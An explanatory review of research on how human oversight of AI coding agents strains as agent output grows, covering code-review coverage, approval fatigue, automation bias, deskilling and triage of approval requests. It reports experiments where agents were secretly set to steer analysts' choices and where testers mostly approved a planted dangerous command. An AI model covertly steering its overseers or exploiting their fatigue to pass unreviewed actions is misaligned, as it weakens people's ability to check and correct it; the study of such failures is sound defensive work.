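Training is harder to replace. Juniors have usually learned a system by fixing its small bugs, and agents now do much of that work. A junior who supervises agents from her first day may learn to review well, or may never learn the code well enough to notice a subtle mistake. People who already have the skill can lose it through disuse. Anthropic's hiring managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgment and less on knowledge of a specific technical field. That makes sense for someone directing ten agents, but a colleague notices that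 a tax fix has broken exports because she knows how export tax works.

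## What happened to code review when AI multiplied the code

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records to examine whether the order succeeded and how it affected code review. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024, almost a year and a half before the order, to April 2026. They also show when each developer used Claude Code or the AI code editor Cursor.

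### Separating AI from everything else

A simple before-and-after comparison would mix the effect of AI with the effects of anything else that changed at the company in the same months. Developers took up AI tools at different times, so He and colleagues could compare those who had started with those who hadn't yet. Suppose one developer starts in August and goes from 20 pull requests a month to 24, while colleagues who haven't started go from 20 to 22. Two of her extra pull requests probably come from something that affected everybody, so the estimated effect of AI is the other two. Economists call this a staggered difference-in-differences design, and the overall estimate is an average over hundreds of developers.

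The method assumes that developers who took up AI would otherwise have followed the same trend in output as their colleagues. Before they started, their output had not been rising or falling relative to their colleagues' for months, which supports the assumption. But developers chose when to start, and the data can't rule out that some of them also decided to work harder that month.

The order itself barely changed output. When developers began using AI, their pull requests rose by about 12%, and the gain grew with continued use. The company reached its target only in the tenth month. By April 2026, the average active developer opened 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 in early 2025. The main estimate links AI to a rise of about 46%, and the rest of the increase reflects company-wide changes. The estimated average effect of adopting AI ranges from 14% to 42% depending on the statistical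 method, so its direction is more certain than its size.

The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests. Each developer also changed 2.4 times as many lines per month. Reviewers therefore had more to read than the count of pull requests suggests.

### Twice the load per reviewer

The company also had more developers by then, so its total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times. The number of people who reviewed them grew only 1.5 times, which doubled the load per reviewer. (These are simple trends over time. With only one company, He and colleagues had no comparison group for its review process as a whole.)

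The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewer checked rose from about 19% to 84%, overtaking human review within months of the order. He and colleagues also split human reviews into substantive ones, which include a written comment, and silent approvals, which don't. The last column of this table uses rough arithmetic from their figures to show how many pull requests of each kind the company handled in April 2026 for every 100 it handled in total in early 2025.

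| What happened to the pull request | Share at the start | Share at the end | Number at the end, per 100 at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it with a comment | 39% | 21% | 65 |
| A person approved it silently | about 50% | about 50% | about 150 |
| No person reviewed it | 11% | 32% | 99 |
| An AI reviewer checked it (overlaps with the rows above) | 19% | 84% | 260 |

People at the company did two thirds more substantive reviews than before, up from 39 to 65, but coverage fell because the amount of code grew much faster. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed increased ninefold.

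The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while her silent approvals roughly doubled. At 300 lines an hour, a 61-line change takes 12 minutes to read, so reading speed alone can't explain why the number of pull requests with comments stayed flat. Many reviewers may have had other work, or seen nothing worth a comment. Neither a silent approval nor a comment shows how much of the code a reviewer read. Still, if reviewers had read the additional changes as carefully as before, they would probably have commented on more of them.

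Reviewers do not seem to have singled out AI's work for lighter treatment. By the end, AI had written about 90% of the pull requests, which the company labelled as AI-written. When He and colleagues compared labelled and unlabelled pull requests by the same author in the same month, people were equally likely to review either kind.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) cites this company as a place where AI review largely replaced human review. That slightly overstates the change, since a person still approved about two thirds of the pull requests. The description is more accurate for substantive review, which people gave to only about a fifth of pull requests.

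### Slower reviews inside a faster company

After the order, AI-authored pull requests waited about 15% longer for their first human review than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. They then took about 20% longer to get from that review to the merge.

The number of review rounds didn't change. It would have risen if the AI's code had been full of mistakes, because authors would have had to revise it more often. Reviewers wrote about 9% more comments on the AI's code, which He and colleagues take as a sign that reviewers engaged more with it, not that authors had to redo more work. Other projects may differ. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. The company's 20% may also partly reflect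 harder tasks, because developers decided which work to give to AI. But the company began approving some pull requests automatically towards the end of the period, which shortened the measured delay.

The delays also appear in the company's slowest pull requests. Among merged pull requests that received a substantive review, the slowest tenth at first took at least 63 hours or so from first commit to merge. That threshold rose to 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. For all merged pull requests, the threshold peaked at 66 hours in 2025 and then came down, so the problem seemed to be easing in early 2026. It came down because a smaller share of merged pull requests received a substantive review, 21% compared with a peak of about 48% before the order.

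The company reduced the rate at which work reached human reviewers by sending some of it elsewhere. A manager who looked only at the overall delay could have concluded that the reviewers had caught up.

### Why the code did not visibly get worse

If human review catches many serious errors, cutting it should cause trouble, but he and his colleagues found little sign of that. The share of pull requests that were merged fell from 91% to 85%, and AI-authored ones were merged as often as others. Reverts, pull requests that undo an earlier change, became a slightly smaller share of the total. Authors were about five percentage points more likely to open a bug fix within a week of merging an AI-authored pull request, but they were also about five points more likely to open a new feature, so they were probably just busier.

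This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. Much of the earlier review may have added little, the AI reviewers may have caught what people would have caught, or the company may have waived human review mainly for changes that were safe anyway. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

Merge and revert rates are weak measures of quality, though. The merge rate is a poor guide when approval has become easier. A bad change only adds to the revert rate if somebody notices the fault and undoes the change. If fewer people read the code, they may notice fewer faults. A developer with an agent may also find it quicker to fix a bad change than to undo it, and the fix doesn't count as a revert.

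At April 2026 levels of AI use, each developer's bug-fix pull requests had grown 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. The researchers had no access to the company's issue tracker, so they couldn't tell whether the fixes dealt with old faults or new ones in AI-written code. They sorted pull requests by title. AI tools write more regular titles than people do, so some of the increase may come from the sorting.

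He and colleagues looked for fixes in the week or two after a merge, but some kinds of damage take longer to appear. A mistake in export tax might go unnoticed until the accountants close the quarter. A customer-facing outage may not produce a revert if an engineer ends it by changing a setting. Code can also work correctly but be so tangled that every later change takes longer. That slowdown would appear a year or two later, when few people would connect it with a skipped review. He and colleagues list defects, incidents and maintainability among the things their measures miss.

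### One company and many public projects

The company was unusually well placed to benefit from AI because it was keen on the technology, did not cap tool budgets and had many new repositories (a repository holds one project's code and its history). Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% increase could be due to chance. He and colleagues therefore treat their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

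The effect on review at other companies is harder to predict. A company with older code might see half the increase in pull requests, which would put less pressure on its reviewers. If it also had no AI reviewers and required a person to approve every merge, it couldn't reduce coverage as this company did, so the pressure would lead to longer queues or more silent approvals. Other companies want no human review at all. *Level Up!* quotes the software company StrongDM's instruction to its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

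Public projects on GitHub offer a broader view, though they differ from companies in many ways. In the peer-reviewed conference paper *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in projects with at least 100 stars, which are roughly bookmarks by other users. Of these pull requests, 61.4% had no recorded review, 22.7% had comments only from AI reviewers, and the remaining 15.9% had a person take part in the review.

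These numbers are less alarming when one compares agents' pull requests with people's in the same projects. In the projects where Duma and colleagues had both kinds, a person took part in reviewing 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the human ones. The human ones were slightly more likely to get no review at all (35% against 29%). The low overall figure for agents therefore comes mostly from the other projects, where a person took part in reviewing only about 10% of the agents' pull requests. Those may be projects where one developer merges her own agents' work without a formal review. She may have read the code in her editor first, which would leave no trace on GitHub.

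In the projects with both agent-written and human-written pull requests, about a quarter of people's comments on the agents' work were instructions to an AI, such as a request to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on the human-written pull requests. A person may give such an instruction after reading the code carefully or after only glancing at a red warning. The comments that Duma and colleagues class as human review also include short ones such as "thanks", so the 30% figure is best read as a measure of how often people took part, not how carefully they reviewed the code.

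Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, followed public projects over time and found that human review of agents' merged pull requests became more common. In mid-2025, more than half of these pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026, the share had fallen to about 14%, close to the steady rate for human-written ones. Their explanation is that projects were at first willing to merge agents' work unchecked, then began to treat it much like anyone else's.

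This is the opposite of what happened at the company, although two of the researchers worked on both studies. One plausible reason is that the company began with a person reviewing nearly nine in ten pull requests, so review coverage could fall a long way, whereas agents' work on public projects was barely reviewed at first. The company also tripled its volume in about a year under a public target, and volunteer projects have no need for such a target.

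The rise in public projects depends partly on who counts as a reviewer. In 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person to examine the work was the developer who had started the agent. The equivalent figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's work if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if she counts as the author. Either choice is reasonable. She didn't write the code, so she can look at it afresh, and she knows what she asked for, but she also wants the task finished.

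The share of pull requests that get reviewed can also recover or hold steady while each line of code gets less attention. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) found that output at leading open-source AI projects had grown while human review comments per line had fallen. The rate was far lower still for accounts that run fleets of agents. Some of this decline may be harmless, because AI tends to write longer code for the same job and a reviewer needn't comment on every extra line.

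### Much more code, a few more releases

If review limits how much software a company can finish, that should show in what developers release. Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026). They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools, and compared how their output changed.

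The tools fall into three generations. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. Interactive agents write and edit code while the developer watches, and autonomous agents take a whole task and return a pull request. The table shows the estimated gain from each, 21 to 30 weeks after a developer started using it. The last column adds the gains together. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a version of the software packaged for users.

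| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | about 1,600% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | about 180% |
| Pull requests opened | 11% | 65% | 72% | about 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | about 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not estimated | about 30% |

Demirer and colleagues found a large gap between commits, which rose by about 145%, and releases, which rose by 30%, when autonomous agents are excluded. The usual summary compares the 30% with a 180% gain in coding activity, which is slightly unfair because only the 180% includes autonomous agents. Those agents couldn't publish releases themselves, and the researchers had no good way to isolate their contribution to releases.

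Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks. In their model, each stage of production combines the output of the stage before with human effort, and the two are poor substitutes. They chose the model's parameters to fit the autocomplete results. If one stage produces A times as much as before and human effort at the next stage stays the same, that next stage's output grows by a factor of

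(0.75 / A³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code therefore raises output at the next stage by 43%. Ten times the code raises it by 59%, and an unlimited amount would raise it only slightly more. This ceiling resembles the one in Amdahl's law. Agents did better at the middle stages than the formula predicts, probably because they help with commits and pull requests as well as writing code.

Demirer and colleagues' model doesn't show that review is the bottleneck. They didn't measure how long reviewers took or how many pull requests were waiting for review. They group review, coordination and design decisions together as human effort, and count whatever fails to pass from one stage to the next as a human limit.

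Much of the shrinkage also happens before a colleague's review could cause it. Excluding autonomous agents, lines of code rose almost tenfold more than they would have otherwise, while the number of pull requests opened rose by about 76%. Before a pull request is opened, normally only the developer reviews the code. She may check and discard some of what the agent wrote, which is a kind of review, but more verbose AI code would also make lines grow much faster than commits.

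Review by colleagues could explain some of the remaining gap between a 76% rise in pull requests and a 30% rise in releases. The way teams publish software could too, since a team that releases once a month can put twice as many changes into each release without releasing more often. Eastwood, who covered the research for MIT's business school in *AI boosts worker productivity*, reports Demirer's view that human processes stayed the same while coding sped up, and that some bottlenecks are technical tasks AI does badly. Developers must still test and polish a product and find out whether anybody wants it. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, says product decisions, compliance and infrastructure also hold up releases.

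A direct test would time each step of a pull request from opening to merge to release. The closest large-scale evidence is usage data from CircleCI, which sells tools for building and testing software. According to O'Reilly, CircleCI's data on 28 million automated workflows show heavy activity on developers' separate branches but flat or declining activity on the main branch. A blockage at review could produce that pattern, but so could failing tests or abandoned experiments. By contrast, Demirer and colleagues' count for public GitHub projects shows merged pull requests rising well above their earlier trend since early 2025.

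The company that He and colleagues studied removed much of the delay at review by letting pull requests through without human review. Its release records could have been used to check whether anything else was holding up releases, but the researchers did not have them. Demirer and colleagues tracked apps after release in four marketplaces. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four. Faster review would not have fixed that, because those apps had already reached the public.

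## How reviewers behave when requests outrun them

From a company's records, He and colleagues could count silent approvals but couldn't tell how closely anyone had read the code. Experiments and interviews, which come closer to showing this, suggest that as requests pile up, reviewers spend less time on each, rely more on signs such as passing tests, and eventually approve by habit. The order isn't fixed, and someone who faces hundreds of near-identical prompts may approve by habit from the start.

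### Less time on each request

People who review faster usually find less, as the developers at Cisco and the patent examiners did. A reviewer may also speed up when nobody is hurrying her, because almost everything she sees is harmless.

Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner found that people miss more targets when targets are rare, in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005). Volunteers searched cluttered pictures, loosely modelled on airport baggage scans, for a tool among other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They also gave up the search sooner when tools were rare.

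Harmful requests from agents are rare too. At the thousand-agent company, where 1% of requests contained a serious error, careful reviewers found about 12 errors a day. If they missed 30%, as Wolfe's volunteers did, they would find about eight. More reliable agents would lead to fewer missed errors overall, but reviewers would be more likely to miss each error that remained. Wolfe's rates imply that reviewers would miss 16 errors in 1,000 requests if 10% of the requests were faulty, and three if 1% were. Making errors ten times rarer would therefore make missed errors only about five times rarer.

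These rates may not carry over to approval prompts. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff let volunteers correct their previous answer, and most of the effect vanished. Many of the misses were apparently slips by people used to pressing the key for "no". In later experiments with more realistic baggage scans, people still missed many rare targets even when they could correct themselves. A developer who approves a command by reflex often has no chance to take the approval back, because the command runs at once.

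Extra time helps reviewers only if the request contains enough information to judge. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a command that runs a set-up script, which looks routine but allows any code in the script to run. The researchers collected 290 reports of agents causing trouble with files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (a few involved both). People file such reports when something goes wrong, so the numbers don't measure how often approval fails.

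### Signs that take the place of reading

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system suggests, or to assume nothing is wrong when it raises no alert, even when other evidence contradicts it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students monitored instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, students using it missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without an aid. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed the recommendation in about two thirds of cases, although it contradicted instruments they had been told were accurate.

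A reviewer can treat a passing test suite as that kind of aid. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers overseeing coding agents assumed that code was correct if it passed its unit tests, which check small pieces of a program separately. They also assumed that an agent's plan reliably described what it would do. Such shortcuts save time and are often right. But tests cover only what somebody thought to check, so the agent that lowered the listed prices to fix a double charge could pass them.

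An agent's recommendation can also sway a reviewer. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* describes an experiment by three Anthropic researchers in which 50 experienced analysts used Claude Code to judge whether a fictional advice programme for farms worked. Each analyst made four choices of method, each between two reasonable options. The researchers had secretly told each agent to favour one option, picked at random, and to argue for it without distorting the data. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if the agent had no influence.

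Neither option was wrong, so the experiment measured how far an agent can steer an expert, not how often experts accept errors. The analysts may not have noticed the steering. In a questionnaire afterwards, 52% of respondents thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's. According to UA.News' *Analysts chose the AI’s position in 86% of cases*, the study covered a single task, with agents set up to take sides. Using an agent may still have improved the work. Three of the 50 made serious errors of method, compared with six of 11 analysts who chose to work without AI, although those 11 had less experience on average.

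### Approval by habit

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes approval fatigue, in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reported becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time. The study warns that repeated approval may come from tiredness or a deadline rather than growing trust. The same caution applies to the very high share of permission prompts that Claude Code users approve.

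Anthropic measured how often people catch a dangerous command. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

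The drop from 17% to 5% fits the idea of approval fatigue. But about 83% of the testers who met the dangerous command early also let it through, before they could have been very tired of prompts. Some may have already had the habit of approving prompts from their own work, and others may have cared little about a test environment that held nothing of theirs. The late group may also have included more testers who click quickly, because they get through more prompts. Anthropic sells the automated alternative it compared with these testers, so a replication by somebody else, with developers working on their own code, would be valuable.

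Jessica Ancker and colleagues, in *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue* (2017), studied how 112 primary care clinicians responded to computer reminders about their patients. For each additional reminder in a visit, the likelihood that a clinician accepted one fell by 30%, and it fell further when reminders repeated earlier ones for the same patient. The researchers found no evidence that a heavy workload in itself affected acceptance. Ignoring a reminder resembles approving an agent's request without reading it, so fewer repeated prompts might help developers even if their total workload stays the same. The study was observational, though, and patients who trigger many reminders may be harder to treat.

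### A threshold for collapse

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, argue that review fails abruptly once the load is high enough. They write G for the rate at which agents generate decisions that need approval and H for the rate at which a person can meaningfully verify them, so G/H is the reviewer's utilisation. They distinguish three ranges:

- If G ≤ H, the reviewer can understand each decision and answer for it.
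- If G > τH, where τ (tau) is a threshold that depends on the work, the reviewer and the tools, the time per decision is too short to work out what a change does.
- If G is far above H, "ritual review" dominates, in which the reviewer still signs but her signature no longer depends on understanding.

When requests outrun reviewers, the result has been called a responsibility vacuum, in which decisions take effect but nobody has both the authority to approve them and the capacity to understand them. Audit records won't reveal the problem, because a signature looks the same whether or not the signer read the code.

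Romanchuk and Bondar describe the change at τ as a phase transition and claim that verification "cannot be partially preserved" beyond it. They offer no measurements and state that the argument needs no value for τ. Their derivation shows that agents can always generate enough work to push G/H above any chosen number, but not that behaviour changes suddenly at τ.

Whether it does depends on how the reviewer divides her time. Suppose a proper review takes six minutes and nobody can judge a request in under three, so τ = 2. She could give every request an equal share of her time, or read some properly and sign off on the rest without reading them.

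| G/H | Equal time for every request | Full time for some requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 minutes each; she judges all of them | She judges 100% |
| 2 | 3 minutes each; she judges all of them, less well | She judges 50% |
| 4 | 90 seconds each; she judges none | She judges 25% |
| 40 | 9 seconds each; she judges none | She judges 2.5% |

A reviewer who gets more requests than she has time to judge properly will judge none of them properly if she spreads her time evenly. If she instead gives as many as she can the time they need, the number she properly judges stays the same as requests increase, and only their share of the total falls.

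The records from He and colleagues' company look more like the second pattern, because people there did more substantive reviews in total even as coverage fell, which is hard to reconcile with a general collapse. Individual reviewers may still have changed abruptly, since hundreds who each gave up in a different month would produce a smooth average. Anthropic's experiment doesn't resolve this either, because a fall from 17% to 5% between two points could be gradual or sudden. A proper test would follow individual reviewers at several workloads and plant errors at each.

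The claim about responsibility holds without a threshold. If a reviewer approves half of her requests without reading them, nobody may understand those changes well enough to answer for them, however well she reviewed the other half. Romanchuk and Bondar suggest making people responsible for batches of changes or for a whole system. For example, a team could answer for the tax calculation over a quarter. It would have time to examine how the calculation performs, without claiming to have judged each edit.

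They also argue that adding automated tests makes the vacuum worse, because a busy reviewer looks at the green tick and stops opening the code. The flight experiment makes this plausible. But they assume her capacity stays the same, when tests can raise it. If she spends two of her six minutes per request running the program and checking its format, automating those steps lets her read 50% more requests with the same attention to the code. They don't test whether she uses the saved time for reading.

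### When sending fewer requests catches more

If each request makes a reviewer less careful with the next, showing her everything could let more harm through than showing her a selection. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulates this with 125 actions that a coding agent might propose. A guard program gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a chosen score run automatically, and the guard sends the rest to a person, so lowering the cut-off gives the reviewer more requests.

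In the simulation, the reviewer's reliability is the chance that she stops a dangerous action when it reaches her. It depends on how many requests she has already handled:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, requests so far − capacity))

The reviewer has a capacity of 25 requests and catches every dangerous action up to the 25th. Her reliability then falls by two percentage points with each request, to 60% at the 45th and 20% at the 65th, where it stays. A low escalation rate lets dangerous actions run without her seeing them, while a high one brings many of them to her when she is tired. Turan looked for the escalation rate that let the fewest dangerous actions through.

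| Capacity | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions that pass at the best rate | Dangerous actions that pass if she sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The set contains 83 dangerous actions. At a capacity of 25, about 47 get through if the guard escalates everything and about 35 if it escalates 64%.

Turan assumed the fatigue curve without fitting it to any data on people, and acknowledges that the result follows directly from it. The formula also doesn't let the reviewer recover. If a break after every 25 requests restored her completely, she would catch all 83 dangerous actions at full escalation, and sending her fewer requests could only lower that number.

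The order of requests also matters. In the model, a harmless request does damage by taking a place near the front of the queue, while the reviewer is fresh. If the guard could send the riskiest requests first, showing her everything would never be worse than showing her a selection, because the extra requests would come last and she would still catch one in five of the dangerous actions among them. If she were not shown those requests, all of those actions would run unchecked. The case for escalating less is therefore strongest when people must answer requests as they arrive, which is common when waiting agents sit idle.

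The labels are also open to dispute, because Turan alone decided which of the 125 actions were dangerous. When AI models labelled the same actions in three different roles, the "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 of them safe and the "cautious" one only 45. The majority of the three agreed with Turan's label 74% of the time. Turan also deliberately chose hard cases, so two thirds of the actions are dangerous, far more than a developer would normally meet. If most requests were harmless, more of the reviewer's early attention would go to safe ones, and the best escalation rate would probably be well below 64%. Turan therefore claims only that the best rate is below full escalation.

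### Approving less and interrupting more

Experienced users already limit how many approval requests they receive. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, when the default setting still required approval for each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with around 750 sessions.

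Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users (a turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops). Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a shift from checking each step in advance, which leaves little need to interrupt, to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder, however, reported that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

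Part of the increase in interruptions would be expected whether users became more or less vigilant. Users who approve each step can redirect the agent by refusing one, but with automatic approval they have to interrupt it. Many interruptions also have little to do with catching errors. By Claude's own classification, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If those shares are the same at every level of experience, experienced users step in to correct or inform the agent in about 3% of turns.

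The experienced users may also have been different from the start. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February had opened about five a day. Fewer interventions may also mean that the agent needed less help. At Anthropic, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled.

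Watching an agent works best for mistakes that develop slowly and visibly, such as a fix aimed at the wrong file. It does little to stop a command that deletes a database in a second. It also depends on the user being there, which is unlikely if she is supervising ten agents at once. Among customers who build their own agents on Claude, Anthropic found signs of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where mistakes may be harder to foresee.

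Experienced users have probably given up some chances to prevent harm in exchange for correcting the agent at better times. They may have lost little for commands like those in Anthropic's experiment, because testers mostly approved the dangerous commands they could have refused. To find out whether the exchange is a good one, researchers could plant the same commands in automatically approved sessions and count how many users stop the agent in time. The interruption rate alone can't show this because it doesn't measure how much harm users missed or prevented.

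### Oversight that wears away skill

An experienced user can interrupt at the right moment because she knows how the work should go. Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents gradually erodes this knowledge, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described the ironies of automation in 1983. As a machine does more of a job, its operator gets less practice, but she must still handle the unusual cases that the machine can't, which need the most skill.

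Mitchell and colleagues hypothesize a feedback loop that could make cursory review more common. AI developers often train and evaluate systems on signals such as whether users approve of the output. Tired reviewers approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, so training on their approvals may produce more of these summaries, which later reviewers will find even easier to approve without careful checking.

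Their paper bases its argument on other people's research, much of it about writing, medicine or developers' own accounts of their work. Stronger evidence comes from Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues' *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025). Doctors at four Polish centres began using AI to spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they did without AI afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain some of the drop.

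In software, there is better evidence that AI keeps people from acquiring skills than that it erodes skills they already have. In a randomised experiment for *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 mostly junior developers learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. Those with AI averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, and those without it averaged 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding bugs, which reviewers need to do. The experiment covered one short task, and it can't show whether experienced engineers lose their skills.

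Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for users to judge, while an agent takes actions that users have to authorise. That explains why the task is harder, but not why people couldn't improve with practice and prompt feedback on their mistakes. Ordinary approval rarely provides such feedback, since reviewers may never learn that they let an error through.

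Some proposed remedies make the reviewer think before she decides. She might record her own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as "What assumption does your approval rest on?" Breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks are meant to limit fatigue, and regular work without AI is meant to keep reviewers' skills in use. Another proposal is to stop rewarding reviewers for volume.

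The experiment with the 50 analysts partly tests whether it helps to record a view first. According to Mediafax, some analysts had stated a preference before the agent argued for its own. They switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed with them, compared with 6% when it agreed. Since the researchers assigned the agents' preferences at random, about half would have disagreed, so these analysts would have ended up with the agent's option about 77% of the time. That is below the overall 86%, but still far above the 50% expected if the agents had no influence. Recording a view also takes time. If it added two minutes to a six-minute review, the thousand-agent company's reviewers would get through 900 requests a day instead of 1,200. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance.

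Planting known errors among the real requests looks more promising. Mitchell and colleagues call these canaries, and suggest that a reviewer who misses one should get a break, a different task or retraining. Canaries provide the feedback that ordinary approval lacks, and they make errors more common. Adding 100 of them to 1,000 requests with ten real errors would bring the share of faulty requests to 10%. At Wolfe's rates, the reviewer would then miss about 1.6 of the real errors instead of three, though she would have 10% more requests to read. This works only if the canaries look like real mistakes, because otherwise she will learn to spot only the canaries. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the results to rate reviewers' performance.

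## Choosing which requests a person sees

Breaks and planted errors may improve each review, but they don't add reviewers. The company with 1,000 agents has 7,200 minutes of review time a day for 48,000 requests. Triage is any rule that decides which requests get those minutes, how many each gets and in what order. A company has such a rule even if it never chose one. For example, if its reviewers take requests as they arrive and stop at the end of the shift, late requests go unread.

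### What a minute of review buys

Reading a request is worthwhile if it is likely to prevent a lot of harm for the time it takes. A simple ranking score is

harm prevented per minute = probability of harm × cost of the harm × chance that the reviewer catches it / minutes of review

Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of the harmful requests she reads. A database change has a 1% risk of causing a 10,000-unit loss and takes 20 minutes to check, so checking it prevents an expected loss of 0.01 × 10,000 × 0.9 / 20 = 4.5 units per minute. A new discount code has a 10% risk of causing a 100-unit loss and takes one minute to check, so the figure is 0.1 × 100 × 0.9 / 1 = 9 units per minute. She checks the discount code first, although the database change could cause a loss 100 times as large. In 20 minutes she could check 20 such codes and prevent an expected loss of 180 units, compared with 90 for the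 database change.

The team works down the ranking until it runs out of time. The score of the last request it reads is in effect the cutoff for spending a minute on review, and a longer queue raises that cutoff. At a cutoff of 5, the team reads the database change only if its risk is above about 1.1%. In Bartolucci and Vivo's queue model, the review threshold also rises with the queue, and it falls when an escaped error would do more harm or when review is more effective.

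The ranking depends on estimates that few companies can make well. If the risk of the database change is 2% instead of 1%, the two requests get the same score, and hardly anyone can tell those risks apart at a glance. The catch rate matters as much. If reviewers catch only 13.6% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, the score of every prompt to approve a command falls by 85%, and their time may be better spent reviewing plans or finished code.

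The score is also the same for a 1% risk of losing 10,000 units as for a certain loss of 100. A company that could not survive the larger loss should check any request that risks it, whatever the score. For this reason, many triage schemes start with a list of actions that a person must always see.

### Tiers and risk scores

A tiered system sorts requests by how much damage an action could do and whether anyone could undo it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that automated policy handle low-risk, reversible actions, and that people review actions that are high-impact, irreversible, external or novel, or that the system has low confidence in. A company can write these rules quickly and explain them to an auditor, without having to estimate probabilities.

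Tiers fail when an action's danger depends on the circumstances. Anthropic points out that the same upload of code can be routine or a leak, depending on whether the repository is private or public. Steps that are harmless individually can also add up to harm, as when an agent lowers a price by 1% a hundred times. The top tier also tends to grow, because people get more blame for an incident than for a delay. If it grows to 5% of the thousand-agent company's requests, reviewers will receive 2,400 a day, twice as many as they can read, and the tiers won't help them choose which ones to read.

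A risk score can determine which actions a person reviews. In Turan's system, fixed rules score the clear cases and a language model scores the rest. To choose the cut-off for sending an action to a person, Turan assigned a penalty to each mistake: 1 for sending a harmless action to a person, 5 for running an action that needed approval, and 50 for running one that nobody should allow. With those penalties, it is better to escalate any action with more than a 2% chance of being forbidden.

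On Turan's deliberately hard examples, the policy with the lowest total penalty was therefore to escalate almost everything. Catching every dangerous action meant sending nearly all the harmless ones to a person as well. Turan acknowledges that this would change if the penalty for a missed dangerous action were not so much larger than the penalty for a false alarm. A penalty of 1 for a false alarm also assumes that the reviewer has time to spare. If the queue is so full that the delay to other work raises the penalty for each escalation to 10, the probability of danger at which escalation becomes worthwhile rises from 2% to 20%.

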